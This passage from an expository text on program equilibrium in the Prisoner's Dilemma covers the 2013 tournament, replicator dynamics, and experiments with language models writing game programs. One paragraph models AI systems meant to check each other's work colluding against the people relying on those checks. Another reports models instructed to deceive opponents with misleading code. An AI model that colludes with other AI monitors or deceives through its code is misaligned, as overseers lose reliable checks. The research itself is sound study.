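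With behavioural similarity and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection at a transparency level of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and one exists at every higher level tested. With a caution of 0.5, full cooperation first appears at 0.14 for behavioural similarity and 0.07 for syntactic similarity. As caution rises from 0.5 to 1, programs need more transparency to cooperate fully. At a caution of 1 they need full transparency, presumably because with any less they would assign some probability to facing an opponent they would defect against.

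A program that requires strong evidence before cooperating is harder to fool, but it also misses cooperation that a less cautious one could have sustained with the same information.

These figures apply to eight small programs and one set of payoffs, and they depend on how the maps turn similarity into beliefs. Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proof searches in two of the library's matches fail, but whether they do is still an open question. If the searches succeed, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no longer a single level above which it is always possible. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency generally allows more cooperation. It can expose deviations, but it also changes the beliefs that programs receive, which may change how they act.

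## Which equilibria programs reach in tournaments, simulated populations and experiments

Two players who can read each other's code perfectly may still both submit always-defect. That pair is a program equilibrium, and so are two copies of CliqueBot, two DupocBots with a large enough limit, and the many unequal agreements that the folk theorem allows. We can't conclude that players will reach an equilibrium just because it exists, which game theorists call the *selection problem*.

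A player's best program depends on which program they expect their opponent to submit. Suppose Row thinks that Column will submit always-cooperate with probability c, DupocBot with probability d, and otherwise always-defect. DupocBot gets 2 against always-cooperate or itself, and 1 against always-defect. Always-defect gets 3 against always-cooperate and 1 against the others. DupocBot therefore has the higher expected payoff exactly when d is greater than c, that is, when Column is more likely to submit a conditional cooperator than an unconditional one. Theorems about equilibrium don't give these probabilities, so people have tried to learn about them by collecting programs and running them against each other.

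### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for readers of the forum LessWrong. Each entrant submitted a function, written in the programming language Scheme, that received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to output C or D. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it received the payoff for cooperating and its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector, so nobody could gain by failing to answer. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once, and the highest total payoff won.

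The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. Margaret Sy's winning entry defected about 80% of the time and scored 39, or just under 2 per match. The next two chose each move with equal probability and scored 38 and 36.

Luck had a lot to do with the tournament's results. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically. When a reader replayed the tournament 100 times, an entry by a participant called Quinn came first with an average of 37.1. It cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else. A program that always defected came second with 36.2. The original winner's score fell to an average of 35.0, which placed it third, and the two coin-tossers averaged about 32.

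Even without the luck, programs that mostly defected did best. The entrants' explanations suggest several reasons why the more ambitious programs did badly.

- They prepared for the wrong opponents. Authors of elaborate programs expected to meet other elaborate programs and tried to outwit them, but much of the field was very simple. Quinn's program gave up a point against each unconditional cooperator in the hope of passing other programs' tests.
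- Many programs ran their opponent and based their choice on the result. A program that randomises can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the match.
- Some programs did not work as intended. One crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran code. Another entrant noticed that his program cooperated with always-defect and defected against its own copy, and submitted it anyway.
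- The program that came last looked for particular words in its opponent's text, and would have cooperated with always-defect.

The format also made cooperation less rewarding. Programs never met their own copies, so a program that cooperated with similar programs gained from doing so only if someone else had submitted one. And because entrants competed for the highest total, they could benefit by lowering other people's scores, which a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself has no reason to do. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1.

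The entries were not in equilibrium with each other either. A program that recognised a coin-tosser could expect 2 by defecting against it and 1 by cooperating, and several participants said afterwards that they would have added a test for coin-tossers. The tournament therefore shows what people submitted on their first attempt, which is relevant to a game played only once, but not which programs they would have settled on if they had kept revising.

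### Replicator dynamics

A standard model of repeated revision is *replicator dynamics*, in which programs become more common when they earn more than average. Imagine a large population in which each member runs one program and plays against members drawn at random. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that runs program i, let fᵢ be that program's average payoff, and let f̄ be the average payoff in the whole population. The share then changes at the rate

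xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

One can read this as players copying whoever is doing well. No player has to reason about equilibrium or know why a program succeeds. But the dynamics only change the shares of programs already present, so a program that nobody runs at the start never appears.

Duclaux and colleagues applied this model to a library of eight programs, with payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. In a population containing only DupocBot, with share d, and always-defect, DupocBot gets 2 when it meets another DupocBot and 0 otherwise. It therefore averages 2d, while always-defect gets 0, so DupocBot's share grows at the rate 2d²(1 − d). Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but a few DupocBots can eventually displace it. Their share grows very slowly at first because they seldom meet each other. At a share of 1%, it grows roughly a hundredth as fast as at 10%.

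### Eight programs and their equilibria

Four of the eight programs are always-cooperate, always-defect, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four simulate their opponent against a simple program instead of against themselves, which avoids endless loops:

- *TitForTatBot* runs its opponent against always-cooperate and copies the result.
- *DBot* runs its opponent against always-defect and does the opposite.
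- *OBot* cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both always-cooperate and always-defect.
- *EBot* defects against any opponent that cooperates with always-defect. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with always-cooperate or, failing that, with a program that copies its opponent.

Some programs in the study come from the 2013 tournament, and not all of them are sensible. DBot, for example, cooperates with always-defect and defects against a copy of itself.

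The table shows what each program earns against each opponent. AC stands for always-cooperate, AD for always-defect, and TFT for TitForTatBot. The four entries with an asterisk each depend on whether a proof search succeeds, which is undecided. They show what the program earns if the search fails.

| | AC | AD | TFT | DBot | OBot | EBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
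| **AC** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **AD** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TFT** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Duclaux and colleagues calculated all the equilibria of this game, including those in which players pick a program at random. The equilibria fall into three groups.

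In the first group of equilibria, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. They may both submit DupocBot or, within limits, choose at random among DupocBot, always-cooperate and TitForTatBot.

The second group contains a single equilibrium, in which each player submits always-cooperate with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both players cooperate with probability 11/18, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. None of these programs could sustain cooperation by itself, because OBot defects against its own copy and each of the other two has an opponent in the table that gets 3 against it.

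In the third group, both players always defect and get 0. Each submits either always-defect or a mix of always-defect and OBot in which OBot's probability is at most 1/3. If that probability were higher, a player could earn more than 0 by submitting always-cooperate, because OBot cooperates with it.

DupocBot has a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them. The table shows why. If one player submits always-cooperate with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DupocBot with probability d, the other player gets 2 by submitting any of these programs.

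1. Always-defect would earn 3c. For this to be no more than 2, c can be at most 2/3.
2. OBot would earn 2c + 3t, because it cooperates with always-cooperate, exploits TitForTatBot, and gets 0 against DupocBot. For this to be no more than 2, t can be at most 2(1 − c)/3.
3. DupocBot makes up the rest, so d is at least (1 − c)/3. Since c is at most 2/3, d is at least 1/9.

A fairly small share of DupocBot is enough to protect the other two programs from exploitation. The share needed depends on the payoffs. If P were 1 and S were 0, as in the other examples, the same calculation would require d to be at least 1/4, because always-defect would get 1 instead of 0 from each failed attempt at exploitation.

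### Which equilibrium the populations reach

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every possible combination of shares equally likely, and simulated each until it settled. All 1,000 reached full cooperation rather than the partly cooperative equilibrium or mutual defection.

| Programs left at the end | Number of populations |
|---|---|
| Always-cooperate, TitForTatBot and DupocBot | 955 |
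| TitForTatBot and DupocBot | 30 |
| DupocBot | 8 |
| Always-cooperate and DupocBot | 7 |

Always-cooperate is exploitable, but it survives in most populations because the programs that exploit it die out. Once only cooperators are left, they all earn 2 and their shares stop changing. DupocBot's final share ranged from about 15% to 100%, always above the minimum of 1/9.

Always-defect could later return and spread in such a population if some outside influence raised the share of always-cooperate above 2/3. This could not happen in a population of DupocBots, because no program in the library earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot does. The model leaves out chance fluctuations and new programs, which might slowly push a mixed population towards the point where defectors can invade.

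The same simulations were also run with programs that know only partly whom they face. Every population reached full cooperation when transparency was above the minimum needed for a fully cooperative equilibrium. Below that level none did, and most ended in mutual defection. At a few low levels of transparency, the populations kept cycling between CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot. In these populations, both players cooperated in about a fifth of matches on average.

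Full cooperation between programs can harm others. Duclaux and colleagues use the dilemma to model AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, where mutual cooperation means colluding against the people who rely on the checks. In this model, their simulations suggest that letting such systems inspect each other may make collusion more likely.

### How much depends on the library

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulations with three other libraries to test how much the result depends on the choice of programs. When they removed CupodBot, every population still reached full cooperation.

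They then added two "trolls" to the original eight programs: CupodTrollBot and its counterpart DupocTrollBot, which recognises DupocBot by its exact text and defects only against it. With these ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Always-defect gets 3 against DupocTrollBot, while DupocBot gets 0, so the troll gives defectors an advantage over DupocBot. In some populations DupocBot became so rare that it almost never met another DupocBot, and 23 populations were still at full defection when the simulations ended.

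Finally, adding CIMCIC and *DIMDID*, which defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's, brought all the populations back to full cooperation. CIMCIC acts just like DupocBot against the original eight programs, but its text is different and DupocTrollBot does not recognise it, so it made up for DupocBot's weakness.

The result also depends on the undecided proof searches, marked with asterisks in the table. If they succeed, DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot instead of exploiting them, and they cooperate with it. Under this assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. The other 41 were still at full defection at the end, though DupocBot's share was growing very slowly. There are also two more partly cooperative equilibria, but no population reached either.

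These checks show that the result does not depend on any one program or assumption, but all four libraries vary the same small set of programs. Duclaux and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that adding a program that always does worse than another would not change the equilibria. Such a program could still change which equilibrium a population reaches, because it may help defectors spread before it dies out. In the library with the trolls, the three groups of equilibria have the same rates of cooperation as before, but some populations no longer reach full cooperation.

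The simulation results also depend on the starting populations. A random draw almost never leaves out a program, so nearly every population begins with some DupocBots and some programs they can cooperate with. In the 2013 tournament, by contrast, nobody had arranged for a well-designed conditional cooperator to be present, and each entrant had only one attempt. The simulations suggest that cooperation will spread once such programs exist and players can copy success, but they do not show who would write the first one or whether enough players would write compatible versions.

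### Language models as authors

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied the programs that language models write for such games, mainly using an open model called Kimi-K2. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match lasts ten rounds rather than one, so a program can respond to its opponent's code and earlier moves.

Two copies of the model played ten matches in a row and wrote new programs before each one. Each first described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python code. It could see the results so far and the program its opponent had used in the previous match, and its own program could read the opponent's current code during play. The experiment compared three instructions:

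- *Payoff-maximising.* The model should maximise its own score and defend it.
- *Cooperative.* The model should maximise its score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming its opponent, and defend itself if necessary.
- *Deceptive.* The model should maximise its score and may mislead its opponent, for example through the way it presents its code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge how each new program related to the opponent's previous one. Models instructed to be deceptive tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly used feints, meaning programs designed mainly to mislead. Payoff-maximising models mixed exploitation with defence. Cooperative models rarely tried to exploit anyone and mostly wrote programs that defended against the opponent's last one.

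The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. They and the payoff-maximising models took some advantage of the cooperative models, whose losses were moderate. Models with each kind of instruction generally did best against a cooperative opponent.

The programs also became simpler from match to match. At first, many of them analysed the opponent's code during play, but later programs mostly responded to the opponent's moves with variants of tit-for-tat. The models were still adapting between matches, since GPT-4o classified fewer than 10% of the later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had done before.

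This limits what the experiment shows about program equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat programs that ignore each other's code get 30 each over ten rounds. But a player who knows the length of the match can get 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond. Two tit-for-tat programs are therefore close to an equilibrium but not in one. A program could prevent the last-round defection by reading its opponent's code in advance, but the models had largely stopped writing programs that did this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore describe the outcomes as approximate program equilibria.

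They also applied replicator dynamics, treating the three instructions as the competing types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative instruction or the deceptive one, depending on its starting mix. In the *Coin Game*, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each coin gives 1 point to whoever takes it, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. The payoff-maximising instruction took over from every starting mix in this game. Cooperation may have fared worse there because players must work out how to reward and punish each other on a grid, whereas tit-for-tat is simple to program and common in the texts that models learn from.

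### Can a language model read a strategy?

A language model that can judge what a program will do might replace the proof searches and simulations that earlier programs used. To test this ability, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of which varied much more than DupocBot and its relatives. They asked language models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

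The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time when the experimenters replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just relying on labels such as "TitForTat". Most of the weaker models did much better when they reasoned step by step before answering. Randomised programs were harder to judge, as they had been for the 2013 entrants. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones can probably do better.

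With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the simple detection model from the one-shot game requires a player to catch at least half of all deviations. The 84% accuracy can't be compared directly with that threshold, because it covers both cooperative and uncooperative programs, and these were not written to fool a language model. A player who knew that a particular model would read their code could keep rewriting it until the model made a mistake. FairBot and DupocBot are unexploitable because a sound proof system cannot make such mistakes, but there is no comparable guarantee for a language model.

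### Learning to respond to another player's code

Lin and colleagues use a language model to improve programs by trial and error. Their method, *Programmatic Iterated Best Response*, keeps one player's program fixed while the model reads it and writes a program in response for the other player. The model then revises the new program using its payoffs and tests of whether the code runs properly. The players then switch roles and the process repeats. Lin and colleagues report that the method works in several simple coordination games and in a task in which agents move around a grid and gather food together. The players in these games want much the same outcome, so the results do not show what would happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

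Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the model always finds a best reply, and both players begin with DupocBot. Row can keep DupocBot and get 2, but always-cooperate also gets 2 and is much simpler. If Row switches to it, Column's best reply is always-defect, which gets 3. Row must then defect too, so the players may end up with two copies of always-defect even though every reply was a best reply.

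Players can also move from mutual defection to cooperation. Every program that defects against always-defect, including DupocBot, gets 1. If Row chooses DupocBot, Column can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by switching to a program that provably cooperates. The outcome therefore depends on how the model chooses between replies that earn the same payoff, and feedback about payoffs cannot determine that choice. The problem doesn't arise when both players use CliqueBot, because the only best reply to CliqueBot is an exact copy, but the players would first have to arrive at the same text.

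Experiments with other learners have had mixed results. In *Learning in Two-Player Games Between Transparent Opponents* (2020), Hutter studied agents that were transparent to each other and accounted for how their opponent was learning. These agents reliably reached mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma but had more difficulty in chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. The neural networks that received only a similarity score mostly learned to defect, unless they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves.
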